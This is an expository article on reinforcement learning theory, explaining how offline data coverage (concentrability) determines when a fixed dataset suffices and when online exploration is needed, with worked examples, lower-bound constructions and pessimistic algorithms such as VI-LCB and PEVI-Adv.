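# When partial data coverage makes online exploration necessary in reinforcement learning

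## Offline, online and hybrid learning, and how data coverage is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the learner, acts in an environment, where each action brings a reward and changes the situation. The aim is to find a rule for choosing actions that yields as much reward as possible. The classical method is trial and error, which works well in a game or a simulator. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) note that it works less well in clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, because real people are part of the environment and early mistakes can harm them. These fields often have plenty of records of past decisions, so it matters when those records are enough to find a good rule and when new trials are needed.

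### A process with two states and two steps

The usual model is a finite-horizon Markov decision process. It consists of sets of states and actions, a number of steps H, and a rule for each step that determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Both depend only on the current state and action.

An example process has two states, Left and Right, two actions, stay and switch, and a horizon of H = 2. Every episode starts in Left, and the first step gives no reward. At that step, staying keeps the learner in Left, while switching moves it to Right with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in Left. At the second step, staying gives a reward of 0.75 in Right and 0.25 in Left, and switching gives no reward in either state.

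A policy prescribes an action, or a probability for each action, at every step and in every state. Its value function gives the expected remaining reward from a given state. Its Q-function gives the expected remaining reward from a given state and first action, if the policy is followed afterwards. The best policy here switches and then stays, which earns 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 on average. At the start, the optimal Q-function, written Q*, is therefore 0.65 for switching and 0.25 for staying. Calculating these values from the last step backwards is called dynamic programming.

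The occupancy of a policy is the probability that it visits a given state and takes a given action at a given step. The best policy has occupancy 1 on switching in Left at step 1, then 0.8 on staying in Right and 0.2 on staying in Left at step 2, and 0 on everything else. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by its occupancy, so occupancy is a natural quantity to compare a dataset with.

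### What each learner may do

An online learner starts with no data. In every round it chooses a policy, runs it for one episode and observes what happens. An offline learner gets a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and cannot interact with the environment. A hybrid learner has the records and may also run episodes. *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (2024) describes this as learning "by both watching and doing". *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a variant in which the learner receives a reference policy instead of records, and may either run that policy to produce a dataset or run any other policy.

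Offline, online and hybrid learning all aim to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. The number of samples or episodes a learner needs to get there is its sample complexity. Work on online learning often measures regret instead, which is the total reward lost along the way. The settings differ most importantly in who decides what the data contain. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), offline coverage is "inherited, not constructed", whereas an online learner can create its own coverage.

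### Two coefficients for coverage

Write d_π(h, s, a) for the occupancy of policy π at step h, state s and action a, and μ(h, s, a) for the share of that state and action among the step-h records. The concentrability of π is the worst mismatch between the two:

C(π) = max over h, s, a of d_π(h, s, a) / μ(h, s, a)

All-policy concentrability is the largest C(π) over all policies. Single-policy concentrability, C*, is C(π) for one good policy, usually the optimal one. By convention, 0/0 counts as 0, and a positive number divided by 0 counts as infinity.

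Suppose the example's records come from someone who chose by fair coin toss at step 1 and stayed nine times in ten at step 2. That person reached Right in 40% of episodes, which gives the following figures.

| Step, state, action | Share of data | Highest occupancy of any policy | Ratio | Occupancy of best policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Left, switch | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
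| 1, Left, stay | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, Right, stay | 0.36 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 2, Right, switch | 0.04 | 0.8 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, Left, stay | 0.54 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2, Left, switch | 0.06 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |

All-policy concentrability is 20, while C* is about 2.2. The gap comes entirely from switching at step 2, which is rare in the records and which no sensible policy does.

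Why compare states and actions rather than whole episodes? Jiang and Xie give the case of a process with a single state and two actions, with records of random behaviour. Over twenty steps only about one episode in a million matches a given sequence of actions from start to finish. Yet each action makes up half of the records at every step, so the ratio is 2, and a modest dataset really is enough. The opposite case is a tree, where every sequence of actions leads to a state of its own. With two actions and twenty steps, all-policy concentrability is then at least about a million however anyone collects the data. (The best figure that any data distribution could achieve in a given environment is its coverability, a quantity that Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced.)

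Good coverage of every policy is therefore a strong requirement, and most of the recent theory assumes a small C* instead. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) built their framework around C* in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. C* = 1 means that an expert produced the data, and larger values mean that more of the records show things the expert would not do. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) still assumes a small C*.

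### Partial coverage and missing coverage

Leaving different actions out of the example's records affects coverage differently. If the person who made the records had never switched at step 2, the data would cover the best policy but not some others, so C* would be 2 and all-policy concentrability would be infinite. If that person had instead always switched on reaching Right, the records would include no examples of staying there, which the best policy does 80% of the time, so C* itself would be infinite.

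The literature uses "partial coverage" in two senses. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, mean data that cover the optimal policy but not everything. *Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning Under Realizability and Partial Coverage* (2023) likewise contrasts partial coverage of a single policy with full coverage of all policies. By contrast, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, define "partial concentrability" for data that lack some of what the optimal policy does. Both senses appear in the literature review of *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025). It is safer to say "partial coverage" when the data cover at least one good policy but not every policy, and "missing coverage" when they lack states or actions that the good policy itself uses.

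Li and colleagues measure partial coverage with a coefficient that sets aside a fraction σ of the optimal policy's occupancy, averaged over the steps, and takes the largest ratio of that policy's occupancy to the data's on the rest. If the data never include staying in Right, they miss 0.8 of the optimal policy's occupancy at one of the two steps, so σ = 0.8/2 = 0.4. C* is then infinite, but the coefficient at σ = 0.4 is 2.

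### Function approximation and fitted Q-iteration

A table of Q-values is enough for two states. When the states are images or medical histories, hardly any state occurs twice, so the learner has to generalise. Function approximation means searching within a class of candidate Q-functions fixed in advance, such as all those a certain neural network can represent. Realizability is the assumption that Q* belongs to the class.

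Fitted Q-iteration is among the most studied offline methods, and Jiang and Xie describe it as the theoretical prototype of deep Q-learning. It replaces dynamic programming by a chain of ordinary regressions. With a finite horizon it runs as follows:

1. Fit a function from the class to the recorded rewards of the last step.
2. For every record of the step before, compute a target: the recorded reward plus the highest fitted value, over all actions, at the recorded next state.
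3. Fit a function from the class to these targets by least squares.
4. Go back one step at a time until the start, then output the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state.

In the example, the last-step fit gives 0.75 for staying in Right and 0.25 for staying in Left. Four in five records of switching at step 1 then get a target of 0.75, and the rest get 0.25. The regression averages these targets to 0.65, which is correct. The version for problems without a fixed horizon starts from an arbitrary function and repeats the regression on the whole dataset.

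Each regression target depends on the previous fit, including its errors. Suppose that the class for step 2 contains the correct function and one other, which assigns staying in Right a value of 1 instead of 0.75. Applying one step of dynamic programming to the wrong function gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 for switching at the start. If the class for step 1 contains only the correct function, which gives 0.65, no function in that class matches the target. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that one step of dynamic programming, applied to any function in the class, gives a function that is also in the class. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, stress how odd this condition is. Adding functions to a class can break completeness, as it did here, but can never break realizability. Realizability alone does not guarantee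 that the method works. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that the version for evaluating a fixed policy can diverge even with infinite data, exact fitting and a one-parameter linear class that contains the correct function.

The Bellman error is the difference between a value estimate and the estimate that one step of dynamic programming would give. It is zero everywhere for Q*, but minimizing the squared error on the records can fail to find Q*, because that squared error also includes variance from the environment's randomness. For switching at the start, the estimate from Q* is 0.65, while the individual targets are 0.75 or 0.25, and their average squared distance from 0.65 is 0.04. A wrong function with less variable targets may therefore have a lower squared error than Q*. Completeness helps here too, because it lets the learner estimate that variance with another regression and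 subtract it.

Chen and Jiang proved that with completeness and all-policy concentrability C, fitted Q-iteration succeeds with a number of samples proportional to C × ln(|F|/δ) / ε², times a factor that depends on the effective horizon. Here |F| is the number of functions in the class and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The bound is attractive because it does not include the number of states.

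The need for all-policy coverage is less obvious. In the earlier records where nobody switched at step 2, the fitted value of switching in Right is arbitrary. If it comes out as 1, the greedy policy switches there, with a predicted reward of 0.85 but an actual reward of 0.05. Jiang and Xie give a general inequality that bounds the loss by the average Bellman error (with suitable signs) along the optimal policy plus that along the learned policy. In this example, the optimal policy contributes nothing to the bound. The learned policy encounters an error of 1 with probability 0.8, so the bound is 0.8, while the actual loss is 0.6. Since the learned policy isn't known beforehand, the analysis requires data that cover every policy that might be learned.

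### Pessimism and optimism

Pessimism removes that demand, at least in simple settings. The learner picks the policy with the best value under the least favourable explanation of the data, so an action without records gets a low value instead of an arbitrary one. A simple example is a multi-armed bandit, a decision process with one state and one step, whose actions are called arms. In one such dataset, 499 records come from an arm that always pays 0.5, and one comes from an arm that pays 1 a quarter of the time and did so on that occasion. The second arm is worse but has the higher recorded average. The rule that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse subtracts a penalty that shrinks with the number of records. Here the penalty is about 0.09 for the first arm and 1.95 for the second, which leaves 0.41 and −0.95, so the learner picks the first. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) extended the idea to many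 steps in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* They bounded the loss by twice the total uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, so uncertainty elsewhere does not affect the bound. The same reasoning works for any policy the data cover well, so a dataset that lacks the best policy can still give a guarantee against the second best.

Optimism is the opposite principle. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the usual exploration bonus of online learning with its sign flipped. An optimistic learner acts as if uncertain options were as good as the data allow. It too would choose the arm with the single lucky record, but it would then pull that arm again, see the average fall and switch to another. With function approximation, an optimistic algorithm can keep every function in the class that fits the data so far and run the greedy policy of the one that predicts the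 highest reward. If that prediction is wrong, the episode produces evidence against it. An offline learner can't collect that evidence, so an optimistic mistake stays in its final policy.

### Lower bounds, and three kinds of separation

One algorithm is enough to show that a problem can be solved with a given number of samples. A lower bound shows that, for any algorithm, some environment in a stated class requires at least a certain number of samples or leaves at least a certain loss. The typical proof constructs environments that produce the same or nearly the same data but require different policies. For bandits with C* of at least 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee an expected loss below a constant times √(C*/N) from N records. This bound stops growing once it reaches a constant. Their pessimistic rule achieves the bound up to a logarithmic factor, so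 in that setting, guaranteeing the same loss when C* is ten times as large takes roughly ten times as many records.

A separation proves both that one kind of learner can solve certain problems with modest resources and that another kind cannot. The term covers three different claims, so it is easy to read too much into a separation.

An information-theoretic separation compares learning methods only by the number of samples they need. It shows that the weaker method's data do not determine a good policy, even with unlimited computing time.

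A computational separation arises when the samples suffice but no algorithm can extract the policy in reasonable time. Jiang and Xie describe offline methods that score every policy in a class and take the best. These methods are statistically sound but infeasible to run, since even a problem with fifty states, two actions and ten steps has 2^500 deterministic policies. Their slowness does not establish a separation, which requires a proof that no fast algorithm exists. Such proofs normally assume that some other problem is hard.

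Other separations apply only to algorithms of a certain form, such as the rule "take the arm with the highest average". Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that for any N of at least 500, there are bandits where the best arm supplies over 90% of the records and this rule still loses almost 0.3 on average. The pessimistic rule's loss on the same data goes to zero as N grows. The records were adequate, so the first rule's failure doesn't show that the learner needed to explore.

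### Two arms, data on one

The simplest example of the information gap between offline and online learning has two arms. Arm A gives an average reward of 0.5, and the dataset contains only records of A. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is either 0.2 or 0.8.

The records have the same distribution in both cases because none of them come from B. Any offline rule therefore chooses B with the same probability p in both. Its expected loss is 0.3 × (1 − p) if B is the good arm and 0.3 × p if B is the bad arm. At least one of these is 0.15 or more, whether there are ten records of A or a million. A learner that can pull B seven times and go with the majority is wrong in about 3% of cases, so its expected loss is about 0.01. A hybrid learner does best because it already knows A's value from the records and can use every pull on B.

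C* is infinite if B is the better arm and 1 if A is, and the learner cannot tell which from the records. This is an extreme case of a general problem. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that one cannot compute C* exactly from data, because its definition involves the unknown optimal policy. If instead one record in a thousand were about B, C* would be 1,000 in the case where B is better, and about 7,000 records would contain the seven pulls of B.

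### Why covered data pose the harder question

Few would dispute that the two-arm example calls for exploration, because the data lack the one thing the learner needs to know. The need for exploration is contested when C* is small, meaning that the data include every action the best policy takes, at every state it visits, nearly as often as if that policy had collected them. When the states are few enough to list in a table, pessimism can find a good policy from such data. With a large state space, the learner depends on its function class, and it is far from clear that good coverage of the best policy is enough to identify that policy as the best.

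*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that in problems that are realizable but not Bellman complete, the gap in sample complexity between offline and online learning can be arbitrarily large even under concentrability, a strong coverage condition. It left open whether adding Bellman completeness would make offline learning sample-efficient when the data cover only the optimal policy, and Liu and colleagues answered in 2026 that it would not.

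## First proofs that a fixed dataset can be far worse than interaction, 2019 to 2022

Around 2019, the guarantees for offline learning depended on two assumptions, all-policy concentrability and Bellman completeness. Munos and Szepesvári had proved in 2008 that under similar conditions, fitted Q-iteration needs a number of samples polynomial in the concentrability coefficient. Chen and Jiang improved the rate in 2019, so that halving the error took four times as much data instead of sixteen. Nobody knew whether a better algorithm could work without either assumption.

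Chen and Jiang showed that no algorithm could do without concentrability. Their example is again a tree with two actions and, say, twenty steps, which gives it about a million leaves. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 half the time, except for one that does so slightly more often. The learner's function class F contains the optimal Q-function for every possible position of the good leaf, and a second class supplies the functions that completeness requires. The bound depends on the size of F only through ln|F|, which is about 14. Yet no dataset of reasonable size is enough to identify the good leaf, even if the learner chooses which leaves the data cover. The example doesn't separate offline from online learning, because an online learner has to search the same million leaves. Showing that interaction helps requires a problem that is hard to solve from a dataset but easy to explore.

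They conjectured, but did not prove, that realizability and concentrability are not enough without completeness, and they explained why the usual ways of proving this would fail. Lower bounds often start from a long list of candidate environments, but a learner that knows the list needs a number of samples proportional to the logarithm of its length, so even a million candidates contribute a factor of only about 14. Environments with few states, all well covered, cannot provide a counterexample either. A counterexample would need an enormous number of states and a list of environments so long that even its logarithm is enormous.

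### Perfect features and a state without data

Exponential lower bounds for linear function approximation followed in 2020. In this setting, each state-action pair has a known d-dimensional feature vector φ(s, a), and the class consists of all functions φ(s, a)·θ, where θ is a weight vector. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assumed that the Q-function of every policy has this form, which is much stronger than realizability. They measured coverage by features instead of occupancy. Feature vectors have length at most 1, and at every step the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data is 1/d, the largest possible value, so the data vary equally in every direction of the feature space. Ordinary least squares does well on such data when the horizon is one step, but they proved that with a horizon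 of H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples just to estimate the expected reward of a given policy (policy evaluation).

With d = 8, for example, each step of their construction has four ordinary states and one special state. One action leads from any state to the special state of the next step, and the other keeps the process in the same position. The data cover the ordinary states evenly, with both actions, but never include the special one. The special state's feature vector is the sum of four ordinary ones divided by two, so linearity makes its value twice that of taking the action that leads to the next special state from an ordinary state. At the last step, the ordinary states give rewards of +1 or −1, with an average of either 0 or 2^(−H). The value doubles with each step back from there, so the special state at the start is worth either 0 or 1. An offline learner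 must therefore distinguish an average reward of 0 from one of 1/1,024 when H = 10, which takes on the order of 4^10 samples, or about a million, compared with about a trillion when H = 20.

An online learner starts in the special state and takes one action, which gives an immediate reward of 0.5 if the state's value is 1 and no reward otherwise. Adding an initial choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering the process creates the same gap when the task is to find a good policy.

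The result is best read as a warning that good coverage of features can hide a complete lack of coverage of states, rather than as a general limit on offline learning. Every policy that starts in the special state stays in special states, and the data contain none of them, so in terms of occupancy the problem is missing coverage. The process has only five states per step, and a dataset spread evenly over all of them would solve the problem.

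Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020), in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*, obtained a stronger result for problems without a fixed horizon, where a discount factor γ below 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Two states and a single feature are enough to make the required number of samples infinite. Suppose that γ is 0.9. State A, with feature 0.9, always leads without reward to state B. State B, with feature 1, gives an unknown reward and leads back to itself. Records of A give the equation 0.9θ = 0 + 0.9 × θ, where θ is the unknown weight on the feature. This equation is true for every θ, so no number of records of A can determine θ.

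### The best dataset anyone could choose in advance

In both examples a better dataset would have helped. Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a good enough dataset always exists, and introduced a framework that gives the offline side nearly every advantage. It pairs an offline ("batch") algorithm with an oracle that designs the dataset:

1. The oracle receives a class of environments and a budget of n queries. It knows the rewards and transitions of every environment in the class, and it knows the batch algorithm, but not which environment is the real one.
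2. It fixes all its queries at once, either as a list of states and actions or as a set of policies to run.
3. The batch algorithm receives the exact reward and the exact next-state probabilities for each query, as if it had infinitely many samples there.
4. The algorithm outputs a policy, or an estimate of a given policy's value.

The oracle's only restriction is that it cannot change its queries after seeing some of the answers. A lower bound in this framework holds for every dataset that could be planned in advance. The bound is on the number of distinct queries, so collecting more samples at the same points does not help.

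The difficulty comes from the same cancellation as in the two-state example. A record with features φ, followed by a state and action with features φ⁺, gives the equation (φ − γφ⁺)·θ = r. The learner therefore measures θ only along the difference φ − γφ⁺, and the next features can cancel one direction in every record. But no feature vector is longer than 1, so γφ⁺ has length at most γ, and a query with a component larger than γ in the cancelled direction still gives some information about it. Such queries lie in a small cap at the edge of the unit ball. The oracle doesn't know the direction in advance, and the number of caps it would have to check grows exponentially with d.

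Zanette's hard problem for policy learning has a start, a middle and an end state. At the start, one action gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Every other action is a vector a with no negative entries and length at most 1, and this vector is also the action's feature vector. Taking it moves the process to the middle state with probability a·w/γ, capped at 1, where w is a hidden vector of length 1. Otherwise the episode ends. The middle state offers the same vectors, with the same effects.

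For each w there are two versions of the environment. In the "minus" version, the vectors always give zero reward. In the "plus" version, a vector a gives reward a·w − γ when this is positive. With γ = 0.99, playing w repeatedly gives 0.01 per step, for a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The optimal value of a is a·w in the plus version and 0 in the minus version, so it is linear in a in both. The learner should start with w in the plus version and with the special action in the minus version, and the wrong choice lowers the total reward by 0.5 in either version.

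The two versions differ only for actions within about eight degrees of w. Zanette's theorem implies that a learner needs at least about 630,000 queries when d = 11, because any smaller set leaves some w with no query within that angle. When d = 21, the learner needs at least about 275 billion.

An online learner needs twelve queries when d = 11. It first plays each of the eleven coordinate directions, scaled by 0.99, and for each one the probability of reaching the middle state equals the corresponding entry of w. It then plays w, and the reward is either 0.01 or 0. The oracle could include the first eleven queries in its dataset, so an offline learner can also work out w, but it cannot play w to see the reward.

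The online learner's success depends only partly on being told exact probabilities. If it sees random transitions instead, it has to estimate w, but in this example a few thousand episodes are enough to bring the estimate inside the cap. The offline learner fails even with unlimited samples at each of its points.

Zanette proved a similar bound for policy evaluation. When the oracle chooses states and actions directly instead of running policies, the bounds hold even if every policy has a linear Q-function. Under that assumption, a learner that can repeatedly query a simulator finds a good policy with a polynomial number of samples. Standard experimental design, the best way to choose measurements for ordinary linear regression, also fails here. It picks at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct points, or 66 when d = 11.

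This separation has two limits. First, linear Q-functions do not make exploration easy in general. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) that when only Q* is linear, even learners that interact can need exponentially many queries. Zanette's online learner succeeds because the transitions in this problem point towards the hidden cap. Second, no data distribution satisfies concentrability across Zanette's environments, so missing data could still explain the offline failure. Chen and Jiang's conjecture, which concerned data with good coverage, remained open.

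### Full coverage and a class of two functions

Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their problem has all-policy concentrability of at most 16, two actions, and a function class with two members that contains the Q-function of every policy. Even so, the number of samples any offline algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With 10^30 states, which is few for a problem based on images, the constants in the proof give a requirement of about 500 million samples.

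A three-step version shows how this can happen. At the start, a safe action leads to a reward of 3/8, and a risky action leads to one of a great many middle states. Some of the middle states are "planted", and the risky action leads only to these. A planted state leads at random to one of two final states, X, which has reward 1, or Y, which has reward 0. An unplanted state leads at random to Y or to a third final state, Z, whose reward the learner doesn't know. The environment belongs to one of two families, and within each family the planted states can be any subset of a given size.

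| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every middle state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Records from middle states that end in X, Y, Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better first action | safe | risky |

The dataset consists of separate transitions. Half of them start from middle states, both planted and unplanted, and none start from Z. Since no policy can reach Z, leaving it out does not affect concentrability. To act well, the learner has to know whether the risky action is worth 1/4 or 1/2, but the frequencies of X, Y and Z are the same in both families. The function class does not help, because it gives planted and unplanted states the same value. Seeing the same middle state more than once would give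 a clue, but repeats are rare until the number of transitions approaches the square root of the number of states.

An online learner takes the risky action a hundred times and averages the rewards. It picks the wrong family less than 1% of the time, however many states there are, so the gap between offline and online learning has no upper limit.

The dataset fails because it also covers unplanted states, a problem Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If it covered only the planted states, the average outcome would give the answer directly. Their second theorem addresses the objection that real datasets rarely contain states that no policy can reach. In this version, the data come from a mixture of policies, and the middle states form many layers. The risky action leads to a random layer, with later layers less and less likely. Unplanted states lead to the planted states of the next layer,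 except in the last layer, where they lead to Z. Z is now reachable, but so rarely that it almost never appears in the data.

The second bound is weaker. Up to constants, it is the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where S is the number of states and C is the concentrability allowed. At C = 64, the smallest value the theorem permits, 2^(C/32) is only 4, and it doesn't reach a million until about C = 640. The bound therefore rules out a guarantee polynomial in C, but gives little information about problems where C is small.

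### Thin data or a weak function class

All these results are information-theoretic separations. They depend as much on the function class as on the dataset, because Bellman completeness fails in each of the hard problems.

In the example from Wang and colleagues, suppose all rewards are zero and a linear function wrongly values the next special state at 0.1. One step of dynamic programming then assigns 0.1 both to the current special state and to the first action in an ordinary state. A linear function would have to give the special state twice the value of that action, so the result lies outside the class. If the class were complete for the policy under evaluation, the same feature coverage would suffice with a polynomial number of samples, even if the data contained no special states, because the learner could generalise to them safely.

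In the problem of Foster and colleagues, a complete function class must be very large. Applying one step of dynamic programming from family 2 to the Q-function of family 1 gives, ignoring the discount, 1/2 at planted states and 1/6 at unplanted ones. A complete class therefore needs a separate function for every possible set of planted states, or about 2.4 × 10^23 functions when 25 of 100 middle states are planted. The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to the number of states, and so does the sample size required by the guarantee for fitted Q-iteration. The two results are consistent because the learner has either a small class that does not distinguish planted from unplanted states or a class so large that it must learn the distinction from data.

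Other assumptions can take the place of completeness. If transitions are deterministic, concentrability and realizability are enough, because the squared error on the records no longer includes variance from the environment. Xie and Jiang proved in 2021 that realizability also suffices under a stronger coverage condition, which requires the data to cover every state that can follow any state and action, including unreachable ones. The missing state Z violates this condition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan and colleagues, 2022) requires coverage of only one good policy, but it also gives the learner a second function class that contains the ratio of that policy's occupancy to the data distribution. In the planted-state problem, that class would again need a function for every possible set. Whether a dataset is good enough therefore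 depends on both its coverage and the function class, so a small concentrability coefficient is not sufficient on its own.

### Whether whole trajectories help

The transitions in the planted-state problem's dataset are also unconnected. If the dataset contained complete episodes, a learner could average the rewards of those that began with the risky action, much as an online learner does. Foster and colleagues left open whether complete episodes help in general.

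Jia, Rakhlin, Sekhari and Wei showed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (2024) that trajectories do not help policy evaluation in the worst case. Their argument starts from states to which every function in the class gives the same values. If hardly any state occurs twice, the learner can't distinguish between such states and has to treat them as one, averaging their transitions in the proportions found in the data. Jia and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the sample complexity that both grow in proportion to the concentrability of this merged process.

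Merging states can make coverage look far worse than it is. In one example, the policy being evaluated leaves a certain pair of states for good by the third step, and the true concentrability is of order H³. The policy can leave the pair only from the second state, but the first is much more common in the data, so in the merged process the policy appears to stay in the pair longer than it does. With H = 30, at least 2.6% of its occupancy appears to remain there until the end, while the pair's share of the data falls to a few billionths. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with H, even though the function class contains only two functions.

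To extend this to trajectories, Jia and colleagues replace each step with K copies of itself. In every copy but the last, one action leaves the state unchanged and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution for that step. The policy under evaluation always takes the first action in these copies, so its value stays the same. The policy that collects the data takes each action with probability 1/2. With K = 11, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through a step's copies without a fresh draw. After a fresh draw, the rest of the episode has no connection with what came before, so a trajectory gives the learner little more than a set of separate transitions would.

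Trajectories become sufficient under a stronger assumption about the function class. Tkachuk and Weisz (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assumed all-policy concentrability and a linear Q-function for every policy. They proved that the number of trajectories needed to learn a policy within ε of the best is then at most a polynomial in d, H and the concentrability coefficient, divided by ε². Separate transitions are not enough under the same assumptions, because the two functions in the planted-state problem can themselves serve as features. The proof approximates the environment by a simpler one that skips certain states, and trajectories, unlike single transitions, show what happens after a skipped state.

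Jia and colleagues left open whether their policy evaluation result extends to policy learning. The 2026 lower bound of Liu and colleagues applies to policy learning, including with trajectory data, but only under partial coverage.

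## Problems with few states, and the first proved gain from mixing data with exploration, 2021

When the states are few enough to list in a table, the learner can use the class of all functions, which is Bellman complete, and a pessimistic method then needs only data that cover one good policy. In *Policy Finetuning*, Xie and colleagues showed that also exploring does not reduce the number of episodes needed in the worst case if the coverage extends over the whole episode, but can save most of the episodes if coverage stops partway through.

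### Pessimistic value iteration

Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so that values can be as high as H. The basic pessimistic method for such problems is VI-LCB, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. Rashidinejad and colleagues introduced it for problems without a fixed horizon, and Xie and colleagues adapted it to H steps. It works as follows:

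1. Split the n recorded episodes at random into H equal parts, one for each step.
2. In the part for step h, count how often each action occurs in each state. Call this count N, and estimate the probabilities of the next state from the observed frequencies.
3. Starting at the last step, estimate the Q-value of each action as its observed reward plus the average estimated value of the next state, minus a penalty proportional to H/√N. An action without records gets an estimate of 0 minus the penalty for N = 1.
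4. Set the value of each state to its highest estimated Q-value, or to 0 if all of them are negative. The output policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

In the two-state process, the best policy switches from Left to Right and then stays there. Suppose the data consist of 2,000 episodes in which the action at step 1 was switching or staying with equal probability and the action at step 2 was always staying, and the penalty is 2/√N. If the frequencies match their expected values, the 1,000 episodes used for step 2 contain 400 records of staying in Right and 600 of staying in Left. The estimates for staying are 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 in Right and 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17 in Left. Switching in Right has no records, so its estimate is −2. At step 1, switching has 500 records and an estimate of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.17 − 0.09 = 0.46, while staying has an estimate of 0.08. The algorithm therefore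 outputs the best policy, whereas fitted Q-iteration could have failed on the same data.

### Why covering one policy is enough

The estimate of 0.46 is well below the best policy's true value of 0.65, and the proof uses this underestimation. With high probability, every penalty is larger than the corresponding estimation error, so the estimated value of a state is never higher than the output policy's true value there. The loss is therefore at most the optimal value minus the estimated value.

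That difference depends only on what the optimal policy does. In each state, the learner's estimate is at least as high as its estimate for the optimal policy's action, and the latter is too low by at most twice the penalty plus whatever error comes from later steps. Adding this up over the steps gives the same bound that Jin and colleagues had proved for pessimism in general:

loss ≤ 2 × the sum over h, s, a of d\*(h, s, a) × b(h, s, a),

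where d\* is the occupancy of the optimal policy and b is the penalty. In the example the bound is 0.37, and the penalty of 2 for switching in Right contributes nothing to it.

The bound depends on C\* because the penalties depend on the data distribution μ. Ignoring logarithms, each count N is about nμ/H, so each penalty is about H × √(H/(nμ)). Since μ is at least d\*/C\*, each term of the sum is at most about H^1.5 × √(C\* d\*/n). The optimal policy takes only one action in each state, so the sum has HS terms, and the square roots of their occupancies add up to at most H√S. The loss is therefore at most of order √(H^5 S C\*/n), and VI-LCB finds a policy within ε of the best from about H^5 S C\*/ε² episodes.

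This bound depends on the number of actions only logarithmically. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this can save a lot of data when there are many actions and C\* is close to 1. VI-LCB randomly splits the data in its first step so that the transition estimates and the values averaged with them come from different records. If both came from the same records, their errors could reinforce each other. Rashidinejad and colleagues explain that ruling this out for every possible value function would add a factor of S to the number of samples.

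### From H^5 to H^3

Rashidinejad and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which corresponds to H^3 S C\*/ε² episodes when C\* is at least 2. VI-LCB's guarantee was larger than this bound by a factor of H², and they suspected that a better penalty and a technique called variance reduction would remove that factor. Xie and colleagues removed it with an algorithm named PEVI-Adv, which saves one factor of H in the penalty and another in how it splits the data.

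VI-LCB's penalty allows for the worst case at every step, in which the value of the next state varies over the whole range from 0 to H. This gives a variance of H² at each of H steps, or H³ in total. But the total reward of an episode is between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H², and the variances of the steps along the optimal policy's path cannot add up to more than that. PEVI-Adv benefits from this smaller total because it uses a Bernstein penalty, which depends on the variance estimated from the data.

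The second saving comes from using each episode for more than one step. PEVI-Adv first runs VI-LCB on a third of the data to get a rough value function, called the reference. It then estimates the average value of the next state as the average of the reference plus the average of a correction. Because the reference comes from separate data, PEVI-Adv can use the entire second third of the episodes to estimate the reference's average at each of the H steps. Only the correction needs fresh data for each step, so the final third is split into H parts. The correction is small, so a rough estimate of it is good enough. With 30,000 episodes and H = 10, PEVI-Adv has 10,000 episodes per step to estimate the average of the reference and 1,000 for the correction, while VI-LCB would have 3,000 per step for the whole estimate.

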